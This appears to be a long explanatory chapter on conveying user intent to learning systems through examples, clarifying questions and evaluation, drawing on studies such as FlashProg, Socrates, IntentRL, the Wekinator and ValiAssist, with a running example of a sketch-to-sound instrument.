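One of the original problems asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the intended answer was the largest whole number. An example with 3 and 7.5 in the list and 3 as the answer would have shown the difference, while one with 3 and 2.5 would have fitted both readings.

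Ten samples are also fewer than they seem. If a model has probability p of writing a program that behaves differently, the probability that it doesn't do so in ten attempts is

(1 − p)¹⁰.

For p = 0.26, this is about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, ten matching programs are compatible with a 1 in 4 chance that the next one would differ. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 300 programs per problem, which the researchers estimate would cost over $391 for the whole set with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the result would show only that the model is consistent. A model with a strong enough preference for "choose the first number" could write 300 matching programs for a user who meant "choose the even number".

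Including examples in a description seems to limit how much success falls when the description is altered. The researchers also altered HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, whose descriptions contain example inputs and outputs. First-attempt success fell by 5.0 to 12.7 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 2.3 to 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench, compared with 35.7 to 66.8 points on MBPP+. The researchers credit the examples for part of this difference, but the benchmarks differ in other ways and different people made the alterations, so the comparison can't show how much the examples contributed. The alterations were also artificial, and real users may leave out different things.

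### Writing a prompt with examples

Suppose the musician gives a language model her sketches as pairs of numbers and asks it for brightness values. If the prompt contains only the three examples from the diagonal, they don't show whether brightness should follow jaggedness or ink density, so the output depends on what the model associates with those words. It might connect sharp corners with bright sounds, as many people do, or heavy ink with darkness, and either association could influence the answer without her noticing.

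She should state the rule beside the examples: brightness equals jaggedness, and ink density has no effect. In Tamkin and colleagues' experiment, naming the relevant category brought people to a perfect score on all but one of the six tasks, and the best model came close. She should mention ink density because a model told only that brightness depends on jaggedness could still make it depend partly on ink. She should then check her examples against the rule before sending the prompt. If one doesn't fit, she has either mistyped it or left something out of the rule. If she doesn't fix the conflict, the model will have to follow either the text or the example, and it may not tell her that they disagree.

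The examples should also vary in the features that don't matter, so she should add a few sketches from off the diagonal. Every pair should be a clear case of the intended task, because an unclear pair like "Hwasong-6: North Korea" can weaken the signal from the others. If she has to include an unusual case, a short explanation beside it may keep the model from treating it as evidence for a different rule.

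Finally, she should test the prompt on an input for which the candidate rules give different answers. If the input has jaggedness 0.2 and ink density 0.8, her rule gives 0.2, a rule that follows ink density gives 0.8, and the half-and-half rule gives 0.5. She can also leave one of her off-diagonal examples out of the prompt and check whether the model predicts its value.

If the model writes a program for the mapping, she can run that program on every example and reject it if any output is wrong. This check would have caught all 20 programs in the graph problem. The same assurance is harder to get from a model that answers each request directly, because a correct answer for one sketch doesn't guarantee that the model will use the same rule for the next.

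## Asking the user to settle what the examples leave open

The musician will test her prompt on a sparse, jagged sketch only if she already suspects that ink density might matter. A system that keeps several mappings can find such a sketch by comparing them, and then ask her how it should sound. The loop has five steps:

1. Keep several mappings that fit every example so far.
2. Find a distinguishing input, one on which these mappings disagree.
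3. Ask the user which output is right for it.
4. Discard the mappings that give a different output.
5. Repeat until the remaining mappings agree on all the inputs that matter.

For instance, after the three diagonal sketches, the toy instrument could show the musician a sketch at (0.9, 0.1) and play sounds with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If she picks the brightest, the only remaining rule is the one she meant.

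### How many questions it takes

A question with k possible answers can at best split N equally likely mappings into k equal groups, so identifying one mapping takes at least log N / log k questions, rounded up. Identifying one of eight mappings takes three yes-or-no questions or two four-way questions.

People also make mistakes. If the user answers each question correctly with an independent probability of 0.9, the chance that all her answers are right is

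0.9³ = 73% for three questions and 0.9² = 81% for two.

This assumes that four-way questions are no harder than the short ones. If she gets fewer than about 85% of them right, the two four-way questions are worse than the three short ones, because 0.85² is roughly 0.73.

A single wrong answer makes the loop discard the intended mapping, and no later answer can bring it back. An alternative system would instead lower the probability of each mapping that conflicts with an answer. After three yes-or-no answers that are each 90% reliable, the mapping that matches all of them has a probability of 73%, and the three mappings that match two of them have 8% each. Further questions can then correct a wrong answer, but they take more of the user's time.

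### Asking about the user's own data

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) describes FlashProg, a tool for extracting data from text files. The user highlights a few of the items she wants, and FlashProg learns programs that would highlight them. There can be 10³⁰ such programs, and telling that many apart would take at least 100 yes-or-no questions.

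FlashProg needs far fewer questions because it asks only about the file the user has open, where many of the programs presumably give the same results. It takes its highest-ranked program, replaces parts of it with up to ten alternatives, and runs the resulting programs on the file. It then asks about a place where their results differ. When extracting authors from a bibliography, for example, it might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The user can also answer "nothing", which rules out both, or highlight the right answer herself if it isn't offered. In the user study and most other tests, FlashProg never needed more than five rounds of questions for one field.

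In the study, 29 people extracted data from three files, and Mayer and colleagues checked 31 places where mistakes were likely. People made significantly fewer errors with the questions than without them, and took about as long. The paper doesn't report how often they answered individual questions correctly. Another version of the tool let users read the program in plain English and replace parts of it. Only 13 of the 29 opened that view, while 27 used the questions. More than 50 other people started the study but gave up, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

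Participants were somewhat more confident in their results after using the questions, but no more willing to trust the program on other files. Their caution was sensible because programs that produce the same output on one file can still produce different output on another.

For some kinds of program, asking the user questions saves a great deal of work. Mayer's doctoral thesis proves that, for functions that turn tree-shaped data into text, it makes the number of questions grow in proportion to the problem's size rather than with its cube.

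### Choosing between descriptions

Labelling an input can be tedious when it is a large table or a photograph of a crowd. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that instead lets the user choose between descriptions of what the program should do. In the paper's example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. The one photo she has edited also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling and one that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. Socrates asks her to imagine a photo of herself with two other people, one smiling but not blonde and the other blonde but not smiling, and to say who should remain unblurred.

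To build such a question, Socrates looks for a condition under which as many pairs of programs as possible are certain to give different results. It sorts the programs by what they do under that condition, merges them into at most four groups, and has a language model describe each group in plain English. It tries to keep the groups similar in size, because the share of programs that any answer is guaranteed to remove is

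1 − (programs in the largest group) / (all remaining programs).

If a question splits the candidate programs into four equal groups, any answer eliminates 75% of them. If one group contains 90% of the programs, the answer may eliminate only 10%. Socrates also penalises complicated conditions and answers, because a question that divides the programs perfectly is useless if nobody understands it.

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, nested data files and images. It found the intended program every time, while older methods that ask users to label inputs found it in about 76% to 86% of cases. The older methods failed mostly because they stop once the remaining programs agree on a fixed collection of inputs, even though those programs may differ on other inputs. But these tests used a simulated user who always answered correctly, and the intended program was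 always among the candidates.

Real people did less well. Eighteen computer science students got 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions right and 64.1% of the labelling questions, in roughly the same time per question. The table combines their accuracy with the average number of questions each method needed in the simulations. Its last two columns estimate how often a user would get every answer right, assuming mistakes are independent.

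| Task | Correct answers: choosing | Correct answers: labelling | All correct: choosing | All correct: labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75% | 48% |
| Nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 25% | 20% |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 60% | 13% |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 73% | 8% |

These rough estimates suggest that real users would often fall well short of the perfect score. Choosing has only a small advantage for nested data because Socrates averaged 5.6 questions there, compared with 2.6 for the labelling method. The students were also working from a description of someone else's task, and people might answer more reliably about their own.

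### Open questions from a language model

Socrates needs a list of candidate programs before it can ask questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to ask whatever seemed informative, without such a list. They tried three kinds of question: invented cases for the user to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open questions such as what hobbies someone enjoys and why.

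The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles someone would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Participants spent five minutes answering questions or writing a description of their preferences. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers. Its score for each case was the probability it gave to the participant's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

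The questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the difference for stealing bread wasn't statistically significant. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

No one can say how many of these answers were correct, because the only standard was the person's own later judgement. People's answers sometimes conflicted with their later judgements, as when one participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. For email addresses, predictions based on written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person, though the difference may be due to chance.

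In Chen and colleagues' table-editing system, a language model also flags unclear parts of a demonstration or description and writes a multiple-choice question about each. Neither system runs competing programs to see where they differ. This makes open questions easy to use for tasks that are hard to formalise, but if the model doesn't detect an ambiguity, the user gets no question about it.

### Several readings in one answer

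A system can also answer every reading of a request at once and let the user pick. If someone asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model called IntentRL to list up to five readings, each with its own answer.

The model was trained by reinforcement learning on questions with known valid answers. For an ambiguous question, the reward was the share of valid answers that the model found. For a clear question, it was the share of the model's answers that were right, so one right answer and two wrong ones earned a third of the full reward. The training data needed to include the valid answers but not the interpretations of each question.

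A model trained with IntentRL found every valid answer for 74.1% of ambiguous database requests, compared with 3.8% for the same model without this training and 18.3% for a much larger model from the same family. For ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the IntentRL model found every valid answer 61.0% of the time. On average, it found 82.4% of the valid answers for database requests and 78.1% for passages. If each valid reading is equally likely to be the intended one, about one user in five wouldn't see the answer they wanted on the list.

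IntentRL also listed unnecessary interpretations. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of its answers were right. An extra interpretation does little harm if the user can quickly dismiss it, but a user shown five database queries may not be able to tell which one does what she meant. Human raters judged that 90.0% of the interpretations for passages and 91.7% of those for database requests matched the answers shown with them. The paper doesn't report how often users picked the interpretation they meant.

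### When the user may lose patience

Users may not answer every question, so a system should ask the most useful ones early. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the system should ask about the table before the food. The paper measures a question's value by how much the answer is expected to improve the final result.

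To train a model on this, they started with very detailed descriptions of photographs and had a language model break each one into separate details. They removed between 1 and 15 details, with important ones more likely to go, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model being trained, Qwen3-8B, saw only this request. It questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but revealed only what the model asked about. The model then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was

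(removed details that appear in the new description) / (all removed details).

For each request, the researchers ran 32 conversations and reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. A detail the model can guess without asking tends to appear in all 32, so it gives little advantage to any of them.

One version of the model trained with users who answered every question, and another with users who could stop early. If the model could ask up to B questions, the chance that an impatient user stopped after at most b answers was

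(b/B)^1.5.

With ten questions allowed, about 35% of these users stopped after five or fewer.

In simulations with patient users, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the removed details, and the version trained with patient users recovered 78.2%. Without asking questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had improved the model's questions and not its guesses. The version trained with impatient users was no better at handling them. It recovered 65.9% of the details from impatient users, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. Both trained versions also tended to stop too early when they could choose how many questions to ask.

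The researchers then compared the untrained model with the version trained on patient users in a study with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The pictures were also closer to the photograph according to an automatic measure. The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions and was not significant when they answered none or one.

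The trained model asked fewer questions, but they were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer replies, so the average conversation grew from about 195 words to 267. No one rated the pictures for satisfaction, and the improvement on the similarity scale was small. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, which made the questions much easier to answer than they would be for someone with only a vague idea of what they want.

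### Learners that notice an open case

Alignment theorists worry that a system may act on a case its examples leave open without anyone noticing. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposes research on *inductive ambiguity identification*, which aims for a learner to detect when its training data don't determine the right answer for a new case, and to tell a person instead of guessing. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end would ideally stop and ask on the first level where the coin was somewhere else.

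*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalises a learner that must either give an accurate answer or admit that it doesn't know, and that learns the right answer after each admission. If it starts with a finite list of candidate mappings from inputs to outputs, it can keep the ones consistent with the answers so far, answer when they all agree, and ask when they don't. Each question removes at least one mapping, so a learner with eight mappings asks at most seven questions. It might need only three if it could choose its questions, but here it has to take cases as they come.

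Similarly, after the three diagonal sketches, the toy instrument could play any other sketch on the diagonal and ask about the first one off it. This works only because the instrument considers a narrow family of rules. If it considered every possible mapping, it would have to ask about every new sketch. A learner therefore needs enough inductive bias to keep its questions few, but not so much that it fails to ask about real ambiguity.

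A system that detects an open case still needs a way to act when nobody is there to answer. Taylor and colleagues discuss a related problem, learning *conservative concepts* that leave out unusual and borderline cases. A conservative instrument might stay silent when given an unfamiliar sketch, which is reasonable in a studio. But a robot holding a hot pan can't always just stop, so its designer has to decide which action is safe.

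Later work has tried to make these ideas practical. Training a neural network doesn't produce a list of all the mappings that fit the examples, so Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), train several networks that fit the same examples but disagree as much as possible on new, unlabelled inputs. A few further labels then show which one to use. Li and colleagues point to another 2022 study that used a pretrained model's uncertainty to choose examples that showed which of two linked features mattered. Cohen and Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), describe a theoretical agent that judges its options by the worst case among the explanations it finds plausible, and sometimes asks a human mentor to act instead. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but it would need far too much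 computation to build.

### Where asking fails

A system can't find a mapping by asking questions if that mapping isn't among its candidates. FlashFill's language couldn't express a search for the word "pictures", so no series of questions could have led FlashFill to the program Zorn wanted. The user's answers may eventually rule out every candidate, which shows that something is wrong, although one mistaken answer can also rule them all out. It is worse if a wrong candidate fits all the answers, because the system then stops asking and appears to have succeeded. Offering "none of these" as an answer helps if the system then looks for new candidates.

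If every candidate makes the same mistake, no distinguishing input will reveal it. The toy instrument can't tell a star from a scribble with the same jaggedness and ink density, so it will never ask the musician whether she wants them to sound different. A similar problem arises when all of a language model's samples reflect the same reading. Getting candidates from different models or features can help, but only if they don't all make the same mistake.

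The user may also be unable to judge the sketch she is asked about. The sketch that best separates jaggedness from ink density is at (1, 0), where the two rules differ by the whole brightness range. But an ink density of 0 means a nearly empty canvas, and the musician may have no idea how that should sound. The sketch at (0.9, 0.1) separates the rules almost as well and is easier to imagine. If she has to guess between two answers, the system will discard the rule she meant half the time, so it should let her skip a question without removing any candidates.

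Finally, a question can influence the answer. Asking a musician about ink density suggests that it ought to matter, so she may form a preference she didn't have before. If she can choose only brightness values of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, she may settle for 0.9 when she would have set the slider to 0.7. Li and colleagues tested for this influence by comparing people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had only written descriptions. Similar shares of both groups said yes to each test case, which is somewhat reassuring, but shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in that comparison, and the conversations lasted only five minutes. People can also change their criteria unprompted as they see more cases. Repeating an important question later, with the options reordered and the wording changed, would show whether the musician's answer is stable enough to justify discarding every mapping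 inconsistent with it.

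## Checking a trained mapping against the user's intentions

Once the musician has answered the instrument's questions and retrained it, she wants to know whether it will play the sounds she intends for sketches it wasn't trained on. The standard way to estimate this is cross-validation on the examples she has.

Held-out examples are good for detecting a learner that has merely memorised its training set. They are weak evidence about what the user meant, because they also come from her, often from the same sitting and with the same oversights. If she never thought about sparse, jagged sketches, neither the training set nor the test set will contain any. If she stored the wrong sound with every spiral, the held-out spirals have the wrong sound too, and the mapping scores well by repeating her mistake. Similarly, the toy instrument got its perfect cross-validation score because every test sketch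 lay on the same diagonal as the rest.

The estimate can also be too low. If a musician records extra examples wherever the instrument fails, her training set fills with hard cases, while most of what she plays in a concert may be easy. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, point out that people who steer a model with examples have no particular reason to choose examples that resemble its future inputs.

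### Three groups of Wekinator users

Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman studied how three groups of people judged the models they built with the Wekinator. Seven composers at Princeton met for three hours a week over ten weeks while making new instruments. Twenty-one students each built two systems for a course, one that triggered sounds and one that controlled a sound continuously. A professional cellist built eight classifiers for a bow with sensors. The classifiers recognised features of her playing, including the bow's direction, its speed and how hard she was gripping it.

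The Wekinator offered cross-validation and *direct evaluation*, in which the user tries new inputs and observes what the mapping does. The composers never used cross-validation. The students used it an average of 1.0 times per task and direct evaluation 4.8 times. The cellist averaged 1.8 and 5.4, but she had to try each new version at least once because the researchers wanted her to rate it from 1 to 10.

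The researchers later calculated the cross-validation accuracy of every version she had trained and compared it with her ratings. Six tasks had at least three versions:

| What the classifier recognised | Correlation between rating and cross-validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Horizontal bow position | −0.59 |
| Vertical bow position | −0.44 |
| Bow direction | −0.74 |
| Bow on or off the string | −0.50 |
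| Bow speed | 0.65 |
| Articulation (type of stroke) | 0.93 |

In the first four tasks, versions with higher accuracy tended to get lower ratings, although the cellist cared a great deal about accuracy.

One cause was a labelling mistake in an early training set for horizontal position, where every example of one class had the wrong label. Because the mistake was consistent, the classifier learned it easily and scored well in cross-validation, but it was useless for playing.

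In the other three tasks, Fiebrink and colleagues think the cellist had unknowingly varied something else along with the class, such as the string she was playing. Suppose she recorded all her down-bows on one string and all her up-bows on another. A classifier can then label every held-out stroke correctly by recognising the string. If she adds both directions on both strings, the classifier can no longer rely on the string, and the task becomes harder. Cross-validation accuracy may fall just as the classifier starts to learn the distinction she meant, which would produce a negative correlation.

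Direct evaluation exposed both faults because she could make any stroke and knew what the answer should be. She corrected the examples and eventually rated a classifier 10 in each of the four tasks.

The correlations deserve little weight because they come from one user and few versions. She retrained an average of 3.7 times per task, and with five versions a correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. She also knew when she had just repaired the examples, which may have raised her ratings. The two faults are better evidence than the correlations, since it is easy to see how either one gives a useless classifier a high score.

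Cross-validation was still useful for choosing between algorithms. It took about a second and evaluated every algorithm the same way, so the cellist used it when a task was difficult and she had several to compare. Some students relied on it more heavily. All five who commented on it took a high score as reliable evidence of a good model, and one checked whether the "Wekinator thought that my model was a good one" before playing it.

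Playing also let people judge qualities that an accuracy score leaves out. The cellist wanted the horizontal-position classifier to switch once, cleanly, from "frog" (the end of the bow nearest the hand) to "middle" during a stroke, and cared less about exactly where it switched. She also watched a display of the probability the classifier gave each label, and complained when the right label was only slightly more probable than another. The display helped her see how to correct the output of a poor classifier that often mislabelled three kinds of stroke. Each kind produced a recognisable pattern of probabilities, so simple extra code could recover the right label.

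### A more systematic check

The musician should write down what she wants before she hears what the instrument does, because otherwise she may hear a pleasant sound and decide that she meant it all along. She can start with a general statement, such as that brightness follows jaggedness and ink density has no effect. For each test sketch, she should also note the brightness she wants and how far off it can be.

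Most of the tests should come from the use she expects. If she will be scribbling quickly on a dark stage, neat shapes drawn at a desk are poor tests. She could take sketches at random from a rehearsal. If n independent tests all succeed, the same calculation as for the ten matching programs gives the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

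Thirty clean tests therefore rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%. At that rate, a concert with 200 sketches would have about 19 wrong sounds. Ruling out rates above about 1% takes 300 clean tests, or 50 minutes at ten seconds each. A single failure in thirty tests raises the limit to about 15%.

These limits assume that the tests are independent, so she learns little more from thirty versions of the same scribble than from one. They also apply only to the version of the instrument she tested. If she retrains it to fix a failure, she needs new sketches to test it, because she has adjusted it to pass the old ones.

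Random tests may miss confusions that rarely matter in rehearsal but could matter later, so she should add some cases that distinguish between the mappings she is most worried about. The sketch at (0.9, 0.1) does this for jaggedness and ink density, and the cellist could play the same stroke on every string. These cases don't count towards the thirty, because she can learn little from them about how often failures occur in ordinary use.

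Comparing two models can help users find a model's mistakes. In Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, 20 employees of a technology company looked for mistakes by models that recognised workers in videos of a building site. All the models were over 90% accurate. Ten people could search the frames only with queries, while the other ten also had a timeline and a plot for comparing models. They could use these to find, for example, frames that one model labelled "no worker" but in which another detected a worker, so at least one of the two had to be wrong. The people with these views found more mistakes, and more kinds of mistake.

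Errors also differ in how much they matter. The average cost per sketch is

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …,

where pᵢ is the share of sketches with error i and cᵢ is the cost of that error. Suppose one instrument sounds slightly too dull on 10% of sketches, at a cost of 1 each time. Another is perfect except for a deafening shriek on 1% of sketches, at a cost of 50. The second makes a tenth as many errors, but its average cost is 0.5 compared with 0.1. Thirty random tests would also miss the shriek 74% of the time, so she should search for expensive errors deliberately.

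Fiebrink and colleagues saw people weigh errors in this way without writing anything down. The cellist was more forgiving of mistakes that a human cellist might easily make. Composers minded most when a gesture they had recorded failed to produce the sound stored with it, and they ignored errors on gestures they didn't intend to perform.

Finally, someone other than the builder should take part in the check, because people learn to work around an instrument's faults. In a study by Zbyszyński, Di Donato and Tanaka (2019), *The Effect of Co-adaptive Learning & Feedback in Interactive Machine Learning*, people conducted a melody in a smooth, normal or detached style. Each person trained a model to recognise the three styles, then tried to conduct in a given style while a slider displayed the model's current estimate. The models were more accurate in these performances than in cross-validation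 on the recorded gestures. Zbyszyński and colleagues conclude that people had adjusted their movements until the model responded correctly.

If the musician is the only person who will ever play the instrument, this adjustment is partly a benefit. Some Wekinator users compared it to practising a violin. But the adjustment also makes direct evaluation a poor guide to how the instrument will behave for anyone else. A newcomer can draw the test sketches instead, and the musician can describe in writing the sound she wants for each before either of them hears the result. The newcomer or a third person can then compare the sounds with her descriptions. The musician still decides what she meant, but she can't change her descriptions to suit the instrument.

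### The user, other people and AI models as judges

The user is hard to replace as a judge because she knows things about her intention that she never wrote down, but she isn't neutral. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, discusses experiments in which people trained software agents with feedback and gave noticeably more rewards than punishments. Grading a finished instrument is a different task, but a musician who has spent an evening building one may be similarly generous. If she listens to the new version and an older one in random order, without knowing which is which, her hopes for the new one can't affect the comparison.

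Independent raters have no such attachment, but they depend on what she wrote. *Revolt*, a project on labelling data with crowds, addresses the problem that raters may interpret the same concept differently when guidelines are incomplete or ambiguous. Even a short rule can have this effect. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine people with experience of building software on language models to set up automatic checks for a model that listed well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. All nine wanted no hashtags in the lists. One wanted a company mentioned only as "#Nike" to be left out, while another wanted it listed as "Nike". Both got the same check, code that looked for the "#" character, which matched only one person's intention.

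When raters disagree, the wording is worth checking before averaging their ratings. Raters can also approve each part of a system separately but miss a bad connection between the parts, as SketchSynth's accurate classifier and mixed sound ratings suggest.

An AI judge, a language model that grades outputs against a description, can practically check thousands of cases. In *ValiAssist*, Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI judge followed a person's stated intention. Two of the researchers revised 40 pieces of AI-written feedback on beginners' Python programs and wrote down the reason for each revision. For each reason, they then took six pieces of feedback and recorded whether each one also needed a change for that reason, which gave 240 decisions.

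GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read the written reason and made the same 240 decisions. It agreed with the person in 65% of them, compared with about 54% for a judge that flagged everything. It flagged 99% of the feedback that needed a change, but only 61% of the feedback it flagged needed one. These figures imply that it also flagged about three quarters of the feedback that was fine.

A judge like this could serve as a first filter, since it missed almost nothing and a person could review what it flagged. It would be a bad choice for rejecting outputs automatically. Newer models may well do better, and 40 intentions from two people are a narrow test. Before relying on any AI judge, the user can grade some outputs herself and measure the judge's agreement separately on those she accepts and those she rejects, because a single accuracy figure may not show that a judge objects to nearly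 everything.

Running the judge several times doesn't replace this comparison. Tang and colleagues also tested rules that their system inferred from the revisions. On a sample of ten rules, three runs gave much the same answers (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement beyond chance). But in the main test, the inferred rules matched the person's decision only 68% of the time.

Shankar and colleagues met a similar trade-off with a mixture of AI graders and ordinary code. They used a few human grades to choose the checks, then compared the results with their own grades for every output:

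| Task | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from medical calls | 33% | 10% |
| Writing product descriptions | 73% | 39% |

The stricter checks on product descriptions caught more bad outputs but also rejected many good ones. An AI judge from the same family as the system under test, like the one that scored the toaster pictures, may make the same mistakes about what the user meant.

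Different judges can check different parts of an intention. The practitioners preferred code for counting words, checking formats and finding exact phrases, because people do these jobs badly. AI judges are better suited to criteria that are hard to program but that most readers would interpret the same way. The user's time is best spent on questions of taste and cases where the other judges disagree.

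### Inspecting where an inferred rule applies

Judging outputs one at a time shows that something is wrong but often not why. ValiAssist, which Tang and colleagues built for instructors who review AI-written feedback, displays the rule behind a group of decisions. An instructor edits one piece of feedback, and the system proposes a rule that would produce the edit. For example:

- **When** the student's code has severe problems and the feedback doesn't mention office hours,
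- **then** add an invitation to office hours.

The system generates several such rules, runs them on the original feedback, and proposes the one whose result is closest to the instructor's edit. Many rules could still explain that edit, so the instructor needs to see what this one does elsewhere. When she applies it to other students' work, the system marks which conditions were met and highlights the passages that met them. She might notice that a rule about "code examples" doesn't match code in the middle of a sentence. She can then select one of the missed passages as an example of what she means and run the rule again.

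Sixteen people with teaching experience used ValiAssist and a comparison version whose rules were ordinary sentences. Researchers checked a sample of the feedback participants approved, without knowing which version had produced it. On average, feedback approved with ValiAssist satisfied 91% of the participant's own rules, compared with 57% for the comparison version. Participants also tried to repair deliberately faulty rules. The repaired rules made the right decision in 77% of test cases with ValiAssist and 32% with the comparison version.

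The comparison version also highlighted relevant text, so highlighting alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Participants said separate conditions made it easier to find the part that was wrong. They also changed their rules more often while applying them, averaging 2.75 times compared with 0.44. One participant wrote five rules in the sentence version, never returned to them, and kept approving feedback that broke most of them.

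The 91% figure doesn't reflect intentions that participants never turned into rules. Participants used each version for only about half an hour, in a laboratory where no real student would receive the feedback. Five of the sixteen still preferred to create rules by describing them, and one thought editing single cases encouraged too narrow a view.

The toy instrument is simple enough to inspect in the same way. If the musician can see that it multiplies both jaggedness and ink density by 0.5, she can tell without any test sketches that it has learned the wrong rule. A neural network with 32 unnamed inputs is much harder to read, so she would have to rely mostly on trying sketches.

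### When the user's intention changes

All these checks compare the mapping with the user's intention, which may change during the check. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) studied this in people labelling data, in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. Someone who sets out to mark spam may have a different idea of spam after a hundred emails, which can make the later labels inconsistent with the earlier ones. Kulesza and colleagues call this change *concept evolution*. Their remedy, structured labelling, lets people organise items into groups as they work, and it made labels more consistent in their experiments. In a later talk, Amershi (2016) explained that it helps people see and remember their earlier decisions.

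Shankar and colleagues observed the same thing in people grading a language model's answers and called it *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started with the rule that every name in the list must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

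One view is that these people were finding out what they wanted. One participant, who graded some outputs before choosing criteria, discovered rules that weren't in the prompt and doubted they could have thought of them otherwise. Shankar and colleagues compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more students' work, and to courts, whose standards never fully settle because new cases keep arriving. On this view, testing the mapping against people's first statements would test it against a poor description of what they intended.

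The other view is that they lowered their goals to match what the system could do. The change from "all" to "most" fits this view well, since nothing in the outputs made common nouns more desirable. Some Wekinator students wanted a sound to change in direct proportion to a gesture, failed to train a network that did this, and settled for something else. If a user revises her standard whenever the mapping fails to meet it, the mapping will eventually pass her tests whether or not it does what she first wanted.

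Twelve of the 21 students changed their minds about which gestures to use, some because their first attempts had failed and others because the model did something unexpectedly useful. The total doesn't show how many students changed for each reason.

Asking whether users would still choose the new standard if the system could meet the old one can often show whether they have accepted a limitation or changed their minds about what they need. The two participants could compare a list of only proper nouns with a list of mostly proper nouns. If they prefer the first, they have accepted a limitation, and their original standard should stay in the record as unmet. If they like both equally, the word "all" was probably stricter than they needed. Accepting a limitation can be reasonable when improvement would take too much time or money, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the system does what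 they meant.

Keeping dated versions of the written intention makes this comparison possible. After a real change, the user should grade the earlier outputs again, since a score that mixes two standards is hard to interpret. Refusing to change can also produce misleading grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable output to stay consistent with earlier grades, and a system that learned from those grades would have learned a standard the participant didn't believe in.

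### When a departure is welcome

The composers in the 2011 study, who valued surprises, sometimes added examples to make the mapping more complicated. Several thought this made it feel more like an acoustic instrument, in which the relation between movement and sound is also complicated. A mapping that moved predictably from one stored sound to the next might have done better in an ordinary test but been less useful to them.

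But they didn't welcome surprises on the gestures they had recorded. In a workshop run by Zbyszyński and colleagues, participants who compared several learning methods described a similar trade-off between reproducing a sound faithfully and leaving room to explore. The musician can account for this trade-off in her written intention by marking some sketches as fixed and others as open. A departure on an open sketch then doesn't count as an error unless the sound is deafening.

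Surprises are easiest to welcome when the user finds them in private and can discard them without consequences. An unexpected sound that a musician welcomes as a discovery in the studio could ruin a concert. If she wants to keep the sound, she should check that she can reproduce it and then save it with its sketch as a new example, because retraining could otherwise remove it. An instructor has much less reason to welcome unexpected feedback, because the student who receives it may act on it.

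### From symptom to repair

When the system departs from what the user meant, more examples help with only some of the causes below. Before recording any, the user should replay the failing input to see whether the fault repeats, and check that the stored examples closest to that input have the right outputs.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| High cross-validation score, but wrong outputs in use | Wrong labels, or an irrelevant property that varies with the relevant one | Correct the labels; record examples in which the two properties vary separately |
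| Wrong output on a stored example | Too much smoothing, or examples that contradict each other | Let the model follow the examples more closely; remove the contradiction |
| Output flickers during a gradual change | Jagged boundary between classes | Increase smoothing; add consistently labelled examples near the boundary |
| Two different inputs always give nearly the same output | Features that leave out the difference | Change the features or the encoder |
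| No input gives the wanted sound, and setting the controls by hand doesn't either | A synthesiser or sound collection that lacks it | Replace or extend the source of sounds |
| Good results for the builder, poor ones for other people | Examples from one person, or a builder who has adapted to the faults | Add other people's examples; test with newcomers |
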